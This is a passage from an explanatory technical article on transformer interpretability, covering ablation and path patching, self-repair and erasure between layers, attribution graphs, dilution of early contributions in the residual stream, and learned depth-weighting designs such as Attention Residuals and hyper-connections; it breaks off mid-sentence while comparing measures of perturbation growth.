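1. Run the model on the prompt and record the logit difference.
2. Choose a replacement for the component's output: zeros (*zero ablation*), its average (*mean ablation*) or its output on a different text (*resample ablation*).
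3. Run the model again, overwrite the component's output with the replacement, and let every later layer compute from the altered stream.
4. Subtract the new logit difference from the original one.

The replacements can differ greatly in strength. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places them all on one scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one, and that its neutral value is 4. Setting the activation to 4 removes the information about truth, and setting it to 2 gives the neuron the value it has on the false statement. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which is twice as far from neutral as the false statement's value, so the later layers receive an exaggerated signal that the statement is false. Mean ablation lands near neutral on average, but not for every pair of statements.

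The choice of replacement made little difference when Oskin removed the components with the largest contributions. The share of predictions that changed varied by no more than seven percentage points across the three replacements. The choice mattered far more when Oskin tested whether a small set of components could produce the prediction alone.

*Path patching* isolates the route from a component that writes a vector to one that reads it. The researcher subtracts or replaces that vector in the second component's input and computes what the second component would then add to the stream. Every other component still receives the normal stream. In the five-number example, subtracting layer 1's vector from layer 3's input makes layer 3 write 0.1 instead of 0.9, while layer 1's own 0.5 stays in the sum. The logit difference falls from 1.2 to 0.4, so the route through layer 3 has an effect of 0.8.

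Each intervention needs a new run of the model, so researchers sometimes estimate the effects of many interventions at once with *attribution patching*, which multiplies the change in an internal state by the gradient of the output with respect to that state. The estimate is poor for the residual stream between layers. Baroni and colleagues tested the method on 480 prompts and found it no more accurate in a version of GPT-2 Small without normalisation, which researchers had usually blamed for the errors. The errors probably come from the model's other non-linear functions.

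### Erasure

In *erasure*, a later component reads an earlier component's contribution and adds its negative, so the two cancel in the final sum. Direct logit attribution then gives the two components scores of opposite sign, although together they add almost nothing to the logit.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model with a 512-dimensional stream. They measured how much of a vector $b$ is present in another vector $a$ with the *projection ratio*

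$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

If $b$ is a head's output and $a$ is the stream at a later point, a ratio of 1 means the output is fully present and a ratio of 0 means none of it remains in that direction. If $a$ is another component's output, a negative ratio means this component writes the opposite of $b$.

The researchers tracked every component's output on 300 samples of the training data. The output of L0H2, a head in the first layer, had a ratio of about 1 until the end of the second layer, which fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention. Six of the third layer's eight heads consistently wrote in the direction opposite to L0H2's output, and together they removed a median of 90.7 per cent of it.

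Two components can write opposite vectors because both respond to something earlier, without either affecting the other. Janiak and colleagues tested for this with path patching, subtracting L0H2's vector from the input that determines what the six heads copy and leaving it in place everywhere else. The ratio after the third layer's attention was then 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on the six heads reading L0H2's output.

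The researchers next applied direct logit attribution to the model's top two candidates at every position in 30 samples. L0H2's scores and those of the erasing response were strongly negatively correlated (−0.70). On average, the response cancelled about 61 per cent of L0H2's score.

The researchers also constructed prompts on which the attribution is misleading. After "either on the top or on the", the model ranks "bottom" above "top" by 1.07 logits, and L0H2 appears to supply a substantial part of that lead. But when the researchers fed 300 unrelated texts to L0H2, its score for "bottom" over "top" barely changed, while the scores of other leading heads changed greatly. L0H2 favours "bottom" whatever the text is about, so its score, although arithmetically correct, does not explain why the model ranked that word higher here.

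This is one head in a very small model. Components in the second layer could also use L0H2's output before the third layer removes it, in which case L0H2 could have a large total effect even though almost none of its output remains in the final sum.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that cancelling is common. They compared the contributions of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. If two contributions are equally long, this means that the second cancels a fifth of the first. The opposition did not appear between layers further apart,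 or in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. Interpretability researchers often study GPT-2, so this may be one reason why earlier work on the residual stream stressed accumulation.

To test whether the second layer responds to the first, Patrawala and colleagues varied the first layer's contribution between zero and twice its normal size. The second layer's opposition grew almost in proportion to that contribution. Among the directions in which the first layer wrote most strongly, the second layer reversed some almost completely and reinforced others. The researchers suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones, but they did not test this explanation.

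The amount of cancelling between contributions affects any estimate of how many components a prediction depends on. Across 18 models, Oskin found that the contributions opposing the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. In the GPT-2-sized model, Oskin needed 23,971 components to account for 90 per cent of the total when ignoring signs, and 53 when letting positive and negative contributions cancel.

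### The Hydra effect

The opposite problem occurs when a component normally matters but self-repair hides the effect of removing it. McGrath and colleagues call one form of this self-repair the *Hydra effect*.

McGrath and colleagues ran 1,209 factual prompts through a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They first recorded every sublayer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred token. They then ablated one sublayer at a time, replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and measured the direct effects of all later sublayers again. The sum of the changes in those effects is the *compensatory effect*.

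In one example, ablating attention in layer 18 made attention in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's score, lowered it less once the attention that promoted the token was gone. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Direct and compensatory effects were most closely related at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92 per cent of the variance.

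Researchers had suspected that such backup behaviour comes from *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

They also use a simple model to show why a total effect of zero is ambiguous. Let the output be $y = x + f$, where $x$ is a component that normally equals the input $u$, and $f$ is the output of a later part. If $f = -x$, the later part erases $x$, and $y$ is always 0. If instead $f$ is 0 in the normal run and $u$ whenever $x$ has been altered, the later part is a backup, and setting $x$ to 0 leaves $y$ equal to $u$. Ablating $x$ doesn't change $y$ in either case, even though $x$ never influences the output in the first case and supplies all of the normal output in the second.

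### How normalisation can look like repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, examined individual attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is about 0.3.

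They found it in several model families, especially in later layers, but it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original direct effect, so that the model did better without the head. Part of the explanation needs no response from any attention head or MLP. If $S$ is the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream in the normal run, and $S'$ the number after ablation, then for a head with no later components to influence,

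$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. A head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so replacing it makes the stream shorter. The normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains.

Suppose, for example, that the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, and the apparent repair of 0.19 comes entirely from the division.

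Rushing and Nanda confirmed the mechanism on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where attention and the MLP run in parallel, so only normalisation follows the head. On the 2 per cent of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, the normalisation divisor fell after 91 per cent of resample ablations, 99 per cent of mean ablations and 100 per cent of zero ablations.

Across many layers of several models, the researchers estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. This estimate covers only the tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, and the researchers limited each token's value to between 0 and 100 per cent because the raw percentages were too extreme to average. They treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement. The paper also describes the 30 per cent as a share of self-repair,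 which is a different quantity.

Researchers can avoid the problem by holding the normalisation scale fixed during an ablation, as Rushing and Nanda suggest, or reduce it by measuring a logit difference. In the five-number example, rescaling by a factor of 1.02 would change the remaining lead only from 0.7 to 0.714. Oskin recommends measuring the lead over the strongest competitor for the same reason. When Oskin used raw logits on GPT-2, the measured damage from removing important components was negative.

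### Backup or standing opposition?

*Anti-erasure*, which Rushing and Nanda traced to small sets of MLP neurons, may explain the rest of self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The 0.7 difference from the head's direct effect looks like repair, but it arises because the neuron has stopped subtracting.

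Ahmad and colleagues argue that this accounts for self-repair in general. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' values step by step from normal to those for the opposite statement, and measured how much each of 81 later components supported the verdict. Support from a backup that switches on when the signal fails would stay flat and then rise, while support from a component that always opposes the signal in proportion to its strength would change along a straight line.

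For 68 of the 81, the support changed reliably with the signal, and straight lines fitted to three points predicted the values between them well. Of these, 52 worked against the signal. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response. Rushing and Nanda's figure is far higher, but they ablated heads, which shortens the residual stream vector, while swapping a neuron's value for its opposite does not necessarily do so.

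The study covers one task, and the researchers chose components whose weights favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity. It provides good evidence for standing opposition in that setting, but does not establish a single cause for all self-repair. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, supports part of this account. It compared ablations with meaningless disturbances of the same size and found that compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

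How researchers should interpret a small total effect depends on which explanation is right. If a dormant backup has taken over, the total effect understates what the component did in the normal run. If other components were already opposing it in the normal run, the total effect fairly measures its net influence, and the direct effect overstates it.

### What ablation shows about early layers

In McGrath and colleagues' model, ablating early layers had large total effects, although those layers had almost no direct effect. This fits the earlier finding that deleting the first layer is catastrophic. The effects of the very last layers were almost entirely direct, because few later layers remained to be affected.

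A large total effect shows that later layers depend on the early layer's output, but not that this output contains anything specific to the choice between the two answers. An ablation could remove the model's preference for "Rome" by stopping it from recognising the word "Colosseum", or by leaving it unable to process text at all. Activation patching from a prompt that differs only in the landmark helps to separate these cases, because it leaves most of the general information in place and any remaining effect is more likely to concern the landmark.

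The evidence about self-repair is also weaker for early layers. McGrath and colleagues, and Rushing and Nanda, measured repair against a component's direct effect, which is close to zero for most early layers. They also looked for compensation in the direct effects of later components, which favours components near the output. If the next few layers can back up an early layer's work, these measurements might not detect it.

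*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) measured recovery differently, by tracking predictive performance layer by layer after an intervention. It examined transformers that make predictions from tables of data. In one of them, TabPFN 2.5, performance often recovered after researchers disturbed a later layer, but typically not after they disturbed an early one. Whether language models behave the same way is an open question.

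### Attribution graphs

An ablation measures the size of a total effect but doesn't show which routes produced it. *Attribution graphs* are meant to map all the important routes at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), building on earlier work. They train a substitute for the model's MLPs, called a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose units are mostly inactive on any given text and easier to interpret than ordinary neurons. Each unit, or *feature*, reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

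For a given prompt, the researchers hold the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values from the original run. Each feature's input is then a sum of terms from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. The link from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes between them that run only through residual connections and the fixed attention. Every link is thus a direct effect on another feature or on a logit, and indirect effects appear as chains of links. A graph of the five-number example would show layer 1 linked to the output and also to layer 3, which has its own link to the output. Direct logit attribution would miss the connection between layers 1 and 3, and a plain ablation would not identify it.

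The method only approximates the original model. With the transcoder in place of its MLPs, an 18-layer model produced the same top token as the original on only about 50 per cent of test prompts. The researchers therefore add error terms that make up the difference on the prompt under study. These terms restore the original output exactly, but only for that input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out.

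The substitute can match the model's outputs exactly and still work differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by changing features in the original model and comparing the results with the graph's predictions. The two generally agreed qualitatively, with some deviations.

Fixing the attention weights also leaves out one of the main ways an early layer can matter. A graph shows what information attention moved between positions, but not why attention selected those positions. When the 18-layer model completed an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it acted mainly by steering attention. If layer 1 in the five-number example determined which position layer 3 attended to, but supplied none of the information layer 3 copied, the graph would contain no link between them, even though removing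 layer 1 would still flip the answer.

Several organisations have since reproduced the method on open models. Their joint review, which opens with a section by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, reports that the graphs were generally sensible, but that in some cases error terms were so common that they blocked the important routes. An error term has no incoming links, so a researcher tracing a decision back towards the early layers has to stop on reaching one.

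## How much of an early contribution remains at the last layer

Residual connections carry an early contribution to the last layer unchanged, but every layer on the way adds its own output to the same stream. The contribution becomes a smaller part of a longer vector, and each normalisation then divides the whole vector by its size. Researchers call this shrinking of the contribution's share *dilution*.

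To put a number on it, let $\lVert c \rVert$ be the length, or *norm*, of a contribution $c$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Its share of the stream at layer $l$ is

$$s_l(c) = \frac{\lVert c \rVert}{\lVert h_l \rVert}$$

These shares don't add up to one, because contributions point in different directions and partly cancel. They matter because normalisation, which divides a stream with $d$ entries by its root mean square, leaves $c$ with a length of $\sqrt{d}\,s_l(c)$. If the stream doubles in length while $c$ stays the same, every later sublayer receives $c$ at half its former length.

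### Exponential growth in GPT-2 XL

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the norm of the residual stream grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer on average. The rate is nearly constant from layer 5 to layer 41, so the growth is exponential. The norm also grows exponentially over long stretches of layers in other GPT-2 models and Meta's OPT models, but in some Pythia and GPT-Neo models it falls in the later layers.

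Growth of 4.5 per cent per layer multiplies the norm by $1.045^{48}$, or about 8.3, over 48 layers. A fixed vector from the start of the model therefore keeps about an eighth of its initial share, and the share halves roughly every 16 layers. A vector that starts with 20 per cent of the stream's length ends with about 2.4 per cent. These figures are rough because they apply the average rate to the whole model, and the stream grows much faster in the first few layers.

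Much of the growth seems to come from the weights, and none of it can come from larger inputs, because normalisation gives every sublayer an input of about the same size. The matrices that determine what attention heads write get larger with depth, at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When the MLPs in layers 30 to 43 receive random vectors of a fixed size, their outputs also get exponentially longer with depth. This test is imperfect, because random vectors produce much longer outputs than real inputs do.

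To lengthen the stream by 4.5 per cent, a layer must add a vector 4.5 per cent as long as the stream if the two point the same way, and about 30 per cent as long if they are perpendicular. The sublayer outputs in GPT-2 XL are too short to explain the growth if they are perpendicular to the stream, so they must point partly along it. This means the later layers reinforce some of what is already there.

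One explanation for the growth in norm is that old information is easier to overshadow than to cancel. To cancel a vector $v$, a layer has to write $-v$ at the right length, but it receives $v$ only after normalisation has removed the original scale. Adding longer vectors makes $v$ relatively small whatever its original scale. The first position in the text fits this explanation. It can attend only to itself and held the same special token in every test, so its scale was predictable and cancelling would have been easy. The norm at that position rises steeply and then falls near the end of the model.

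The erasure of L0H2's output and the opposition between neighbouring layers show that layers do cancel earlier contributions. But those layers cancel vectors written only a layer or two earlier, and the scale of the stream has probably changed little in between. Patrawala and colleagues found no such opposition in GPT-2, so overshadowing may be more typical of GPT-2 than of newer models.

An early contribution that makes up a small share of the stream's length can still play a large part in the decision. The final normalisation divides all contributions by the same number, so the ranking of two answers depends only on what the layers add along the direction that separates them. Suppose an early contribution gives "Rome" a lead of 2.0 over "Paris", and later layers make the stream eight times as long without adding anything along that direction. The lead shrinks to 0.25, and "Rome" goes from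 7.4 times as probable as "Paris" to 1.3 times, but it still ranks first. A short vector that points strongly towards "Paris" could change the answer more than all that growth.

### The effective layer horizon

If old contributions fade enough, later layers might work equally well without them. The *effective layer horizon* is the smallest number $k$ for which a model behaves essentially as before when each layer receives only the outputs of the $k$ layers before it:

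$$h_n^{(k)} = \sum_{i=n-k}^{n-1} (a_i + m_i)$$

With a horizon of 1, every computation would have to pass through every layer in turn. If an important path ran directly from the first layer to the last, the horizon would have to equal the full depth of the model. A short horizon would therefore be evidence against applying Veit and colleagues' account of many short paths to language models.

In one experiment, GPT-2 XL's *loss* (the average negative log of the probability it gives to the correct next token) was nearly 9 at the shortest horizons. It fell most steeply between horizons of 10 and 25, then approached its normal value of 3.14. GPT-2 Small seemed too shallow to have a horizon shorter than its full depth.

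The curve partly reflects how the test works. A horizon of 40 removes nothing from the first 40 layers and affects only the last eight, so the loss has to recover as the horizon approaches the model's depth, even if old contributions matter a lot. A fairer test would apply horizons of up to 20 only to layers after the twentieth, so that every horizon affects the same layers. Truncation also shortens the residual stream vector, so normalisation scales up whatever remains, a condition the model was not trained on.

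### What offsets dilution

Early layers write while the stream is still short, so their contributions start as a large share of its length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first layer of a 48-layer model adds a vector three times as long as the embedding and perpendicular to it, which gives that vector 95 per cent of the stream's length. If every later layer adds a perpendicular vector 30 per cent as long as the stream, the first layer's share falls to about 12.5 per cent by the end, roughly the same as the 29th layer's. The layers just after the first end up with the smallest shares. Late layers may add less than this example assumes, since *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found that they change the stream relatively little.

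Later layers can also copy or strengthen an early vector. If layer 20 reads what layer 2 wrote and writes it again at the current scale, the information regains its share of the residual stream, and later layers can use the copy instead of the original. A truncation test would then show a short horizon even though the information came from layer 2. Layer 2 could still have a large total effect, because ablating it would remove both the original and the copy.

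A later sublayer can also compensate for a faint input by learning larger weights for the directions it reads. A weight eight times as large makes up for an eightfold dilution. But the larger weight amplifies anything else the stream contains in that direction too, so dilution does the most damage where several contributions share a direction.

### The current token and the next one

The identity path carries the current token's embedding all the way to the output, but the stream there has to predict the next token. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* that this creates a conflict within the stream. They tried to find the depth at which the stream switches from representing the current token to representing the next.

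Researchers applied the logit lens to Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google. In a passage containing the words "musical chord into the intensities", the residual stream at "chord" decodes to "chord" up to layer 9, then mostly to the unrelated word "itself", and from layer 18 to "into", the correct next word. At "musical", the stream still decodes to "musical" at layer 20. On 1,000 Wikipedia sequences, they counted how often the current token and the correct next token each ranked among the lens's top five, and found that the balance shifts toward the next token at around layer 17.

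A top-five count can change abruptly when the stream itself changes gradually, so they also measured where the stream lies between the two tokens' embeddings, $e_{\text{cur}}$ and $e_{\text{next}}$. In symbols, this position is

$$p(h) = \frac{(h - e_{\text{cur}})\cdot(e_{\text{next}} - e_{\text{cur}})}{\lVert e_{\text{next}} - e_{\text{cur}} \rVert^2}$$

which is 0 at the current token's embedding and 1 at the next token's. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed a similar shift at other depths.

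Gemma uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its output, so the logit lens is almost certain to return the current token at the start. The early part of the result therefore shows mainly how long the embedding remains prominent, not that it does any harm. To test for harm, Lys and colleagues trained 12-layer models with 150 million parameters and weakened the residual connection at one layer:

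$$x_{l+1} = \alpha\,x_l + F_l(\text{LN}(x_l)), \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

Here $x_l$ is the stream, $F_l$ the layer's computation and LN normalisation. Removing the connection entirely ($\alpha = 0$) made training worse. In a second version, the model learned which layer to weaken.

| Test text | Ordinary model, accuracy (%) | Gain with a fixed layer weakened (points) | Gain with a learned choice of layer (points) |
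|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | 28.46 | +0.16 | +0.29 |
| LAMBADA | 32.99 | +0.39 | +0.53 |
| OpenWebText | 34.74 | +0.10 | +0.76 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 38.87 | +0.11 | +0.32 |

All the gains are below one percentage point, in small models, and the researchers don't report how much results vary between training runs. Weakening the residual connection at a single layer helped most at the first layer. Unrolling the equation shows that weakening it at layer $l$ multiplies the embedding and the contributions of all layers before $l$ by $\alpha$, so at the first layer it weakens only the embedding. That fits the idea that the embedding interferes. However, the learned version ended up weakening the connection at the last layer, which reduces everything except that layer's own contribution, so its gains could just as well come from giving the last layer more weight.

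### Letting the model choose the weights

Several recent architectures let a model learn how much weight each earlier contribution receives, and so test whether adding them all up equally is the best choice. To compare the designs, number the sublayers from 1, and let $v_0$ be the embedding and $v_i$ the output of sublayer $i$. The input to sublayer $l$ is then

$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} M_{i \to l}\, v_i$$

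In an ordinary transformer, every weight $M_{i\to l}$ is 1. Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, a report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, argues that equal weights bury early information and force later layers to write ever longer vectors to have any influence. *Attention Residuals* replaces the equal weights with attention over depth:

$$M_{i \to l} = \frac{\exp\big(w_l \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1}\exp\big(w_l \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(v_j)\big)}$$

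Each sublayer has one learned vector $w_l$, which it compares with every earlier contribution at the same token position to set that contribution's weight. Root-mean-square normalisation (RMSNorm) prevents a contribution from getting a high weight just because its vector is long. The weights add up to one, and they vary with the text because the contributions vary with it.

Training starts with $w_l = 0$, which gives all contributions the same weight. Each sublayer's input is then the average of the contributions instead of their sum, but the sublayer normalises its input first, which removes the difference in scale, so the model computes the same thing as an ordinary transformer. Training could leave the weights equal if that were best.

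Keeping every contribution available takes a lot of memory in a large model, so the more practical version, *Block Attention Residuals*, adds up the contributions within each block of consecutive layers. It then applies attention to about eight block totals and the embedding. All contributions in a finished block share one weight.

*Hyper-connections*, which *Hyper-Connections* (2024) introduced earlier, widen the stream instead. The model carries $m$ parallel streams, often four, as the rows of a matrix $X_l$:

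$$h_l = r_l X_l, \qquad X_{l+1} = A_l X_l + b_l v_l$$

The row of numbers $r_l$ sets how much the sublayer reads from each stream, the column $b_l$ sets how much it writes to each, and the $m \times m$ matrix $A_l$ mixes the streams. With $v_l$ written as a row, unrolling these equations gives

$$M_{i\to l} = r_l\,A_{l-1}\cdots A_{i+1}\,b_i$$

An early contribution thus passes through a chain of mixing matrices before reaching a later sublayer, whereas Attention Residuals retrieves the contribution, or its block's total, directly. A long chain can make training unstable if the matrices repeatedly enlarge or shrink what they carry. A later version, *manifold-constrained hyper-connections* (mHC), therefore requires the entries of $A_l$ to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to approximately one. Mixing can then move a vector between streams but leaves the sum of the streams nearly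 unchanged.

In practice the streams may hardly mix. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) examined three designs with this constraint in a 28-layer model and found that the largest entry in a typical row of $A_l$ was close to 1. Each stream therefore passed on its contents almost unchanged, like an ordinary residual connection. When $A_l$ is the identity matrix, the weight reduces to $r_l b_i$, so the model can give more weight to an early contribution only through how layers write to and read from the streams.

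### The weights that models learn

In the Kimi Team's 16-layer model, each sublayer gives most weight to the sublayer just before it, though a few also give weight to much earlier ones. The embedding keeps a noticeable weight throughout the model, especially in the inputs to attention, while MLPs rely more on recent contributions. *Open Attention Residuals*, a public reimplementation, also found that many layers give the embedding significant weight.

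*Hyper-Connections* reports a similar pattern in a model with one billion parameters. Layers generally rely on a few neighbours, but most later ones also often use layers 0 and 2. The embedding feeds into most layers but not into the final output. According to the paper, this is because keeping the current token's embedding in the output usually harms next-token prediction, especially when the model uses the same matrix for embeddings and output.

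The embedding may be more useful as an input to later layers, which use the current token's identity, than as a direct contribution to the prediction. This could reconcile the embedding's persistent weight with Lys and colleagues' finding that weakening the embedding can help. If so, its influence should be mostly indirect.

A contribution's weight in Attention Residuals still does not measure its influence. The formula normalises the contributions when computing the weights but not when adding them up, so a long vector with a small weight can supply more of a sublayer's input than a short vector with a large weight. The weight also does not show whether the sublayer uses that contribution.

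In these models, direct logit attribution has to multiply each contribution by its weight in the final mixture. Ablation is also harder to interpret, because changing an early contribution changes the weights of all the others.

### Does unequal weighting help?

The Kimi Team trained models of five sizes and estimated that Block Attention Residuals matches the loss of an ordinary transformer trained with 1.25 times as much computation. It then trained two versions of a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The version with Block Attention Residuals did better on 14 of 15 benchmarks and equally well on the other. Its score rose from 36.9 to 44.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 73.5 to 74.6 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In this version, the lengths of the layers' outputs rose and fell within a limited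 range instead of growing steadily with depth.

Other groups have found similar gains. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, estimated savings equivalent to 1.35 times the computation for Attention Residuals, 1.30 times for mHC, and 1.58 times for their design, which retrieves several versions of each contribution. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Attention Residuals*, combined depth attention with two parallel streams and also improved on the original method.

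*Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) is the exception. It reports that Attention Residuals did slightly better than ordinary residual connections in models with 220 and 533 million parameters, but worse in models with 1 billion and 7.6 billion.

| Study and model size | Ordinary residual connections, loss | mHC | Attention Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Team, 436 million active parameters | 1.766 | 1.747 | 1.737 |
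| Yu and colleagues, 1 billion | 2.716 | – | 2.704 |
| Yu and colleagues, 7 billion | 2.814 | – | 2.785 |
| Qin and colleagues, 18 billion | 1.799 | 1.776 | 1.769 |
| Luo and colleagues, 7.6 billion | 2.858 | – | 2.922 |

Only losses in the same row are comparable, because the studies used different data. A reduction of 0.03 means the model gives the correct token about 3 per cent more probability on average.

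The negative result probably says little about the original method. Luo and colleagues wrote their own version, in which attention selects among running sums of the stream instead of individual contributions. Leaving aside the points where their version resets the stream, a weighted average of running sums $x_j = v_0 + v_1 + \dots + v_j$ works out as

$$\sum_{j=0}^{l-1} \alpha_j x_j = v_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{l-1}\Big(\sum_{j=i}^{l-1} \alpha_j\Big) v_i$$

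The embedding always has a weight of one, and no contribution can have more weight than an earlier one. The running sums also become more alike with depth, which makes it hard for attention to pick one out. In the deep layers, the largest attention weight fell to about 0.2. The 7.6-billion-parameter models were trained on only about 1.3 billion tokens, which is very little for their size.

Luo and colleagues' alternative keeps the ordinary stream and adds a weighted selection of contributions to it, so each has a total weight of $1 + \alpha_i$. This reduced the loss of the largest model from 2.858 to 2.773. González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, also keep the ordinary sum. In the simplest form of their design, each sublayer stores its output $v_i$ under a label vector $k_i$, and a later sublayer with a query $q$ receives

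$$\sum_i \big(1 + k_i \cdot q\big)\,v_i$$

where the embedding has a label too. A more elaborate version had lower loss than ordinary residual connections, mHC and Attention Residuals in models with 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Equal accumulation may thus be a good starting point that lacks only a way to pick out particular contributions.

In the Kimi Team's experiments, attention over depth lowered the loss from 1.766 to 1.737. Learned weights that stay the same for every text achieved more than half of that improvement, with a loss of 1.749. But DenseFormer, an earlier design that also uses fixed learned weights, brought no improvement (1.767), so the benefit of fixed weights seems to depend on the details of the design.

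Another variant gives each sublayer only the embedding and the last eight sublayer outputs, much like imposing a layer horizon throughout training. Its loss was 1.764, about the same as that of the ordinary transformer, which receives the full sum. A model trained under this restriction can do about as well, presumably because its layers relay the information that later layers use. Direct access to older contributions accounts for most of the further improvement to 1.737.

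Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses Attention Residuals and DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses mHC, both at a scale of about a trillion parameters, according to Qin and colleagues. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes the improvement in Kimi K3 as small but consistent, with about 4 per cent more computation in training and 2 per cent more in use. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports another large model that uses the block version, with four transformer layers in each block.

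### The case for a growing stream

*LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) argues that the growth of the residual stream is useful because it reflects a code for depth, whereas most of this work treats it as a defect. Srivastava and Kanan examined the learned normalisation gains of 16 language models from nine families. The gains before the MLPs increase with depth and their direction changes steadily, so size and direction together identify the layer. In Llama 2 7B, about 99 per cent of the entries follow the same upward trend, while a few outliers produce most of the change in direction.

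Their method, LayerRoPE, builds this pattern into the model. All layers share one vector of gains $g$, and layer $l$ (counting from 0) uses

$$g_l = e^{a}\,(l+1)^{b}\;R_l\,g$$

where $a$ and $b$ are learned numbers and $R_l$ is a rotation that depends on depth. The method applies such gains both to what a sublayer reads from the stream and to what it writes.

A LayerRoPE model with 1.3 billion parameters needed an estimated 3.4 times less computation to reach the same loss as an ordinary pre-normalised model. In a separate test on narrow models, LayerRoPE kept improving up to 512 layers, while an ordinary model stopped improving after 256. The trained LayerRoPE models reduced what sublayers read from the residual stream and increased what they wrote to it, so the stream grew even more than usual, reaching four times the ordinary model's final variance. In models that also normalise each sublayer's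 output, LayerRoPE increased the variance 94-fold.

Four times the variance means the stream is about twice as long, so an early vector of a given length would make up half its usual share. Yet these models predicted better, which is good evidence that growth is not harmful in itself and that an early contribution's share is a poor measure of how well a model uses its depth.

The evidence for a depth *code* is weaker. The gains are fixed properties of each layer, and a layer with its own weights doesn't need a signal of its depth. LayerRoPE's success could simply mean that sublayers at different depths should read and write at different scales. Srivastava and Kanan's main comparisons are with other normalisation schemes, not Attention Residuals or hyper-connections, so they don't show whether regulating the scale of a growing stream works better than selecting among its contributions.

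## When a small difference in the input grows across layers

Dilution shrinks a fixed vector's share of the stream, but a change to an early layer's output can also alter what later layers add. The change grows on its way to the output if those alterations reinforce it and shrinks if they oppose it. Researchers study this by comparing two runs of the same model, for example with and without noise at layer 2. Recent studies disagree about whether the difference between the runs grows or shrinks. Much of the disagreement comes from how large the difference is at first, its direction, and how researchers measure it.

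### Three measures of growth

Let $h_l$ be the stream at layer $l$ in the ordinary run, $\tilde h_l$ the stream in the altered run, and $\delta_l = \tilde h_l - h_l$ the difference. There are three common ways to measure it:

- The *absolute distance* is the length of the difference, $\lVert \delta_l \rVert$.
- The *relative distance* is $R_l = \lVert \delta_l \rVert / \lVert h_l \rVert$. *Amplification* is growth in this quantity across layers, and *absorption* is shrinkage.
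- The *change in the logit difference* is the effect on the final choice between two answers.

Suppose a difference points in the direction that separates two answers and grows by 10 per cent per layer, while the stream grows by 4.5 per cent per layer, the average rate in GPT-2 XL. After 32 layers, the difference is about 21 times as long. But the stream is about 4.1 times as long, and the final normalisation divides by that length, so the effect on the logit difference has grown only about 5.2-fold:

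$$\left(\frac{1.10}{1.045}\right)^{32} \approx 5.2$$

A difference that was worth 0.1 logits at the start is then worth 0.52 at the end.

Some studies instead use the *cosine distance*, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two streams. For a small difference at right angles to the stream, this is about $R_l^2/2$, so it exaggerates both growth and shrinkage. In the same growing stream, the measures change over 32 layers as follows:

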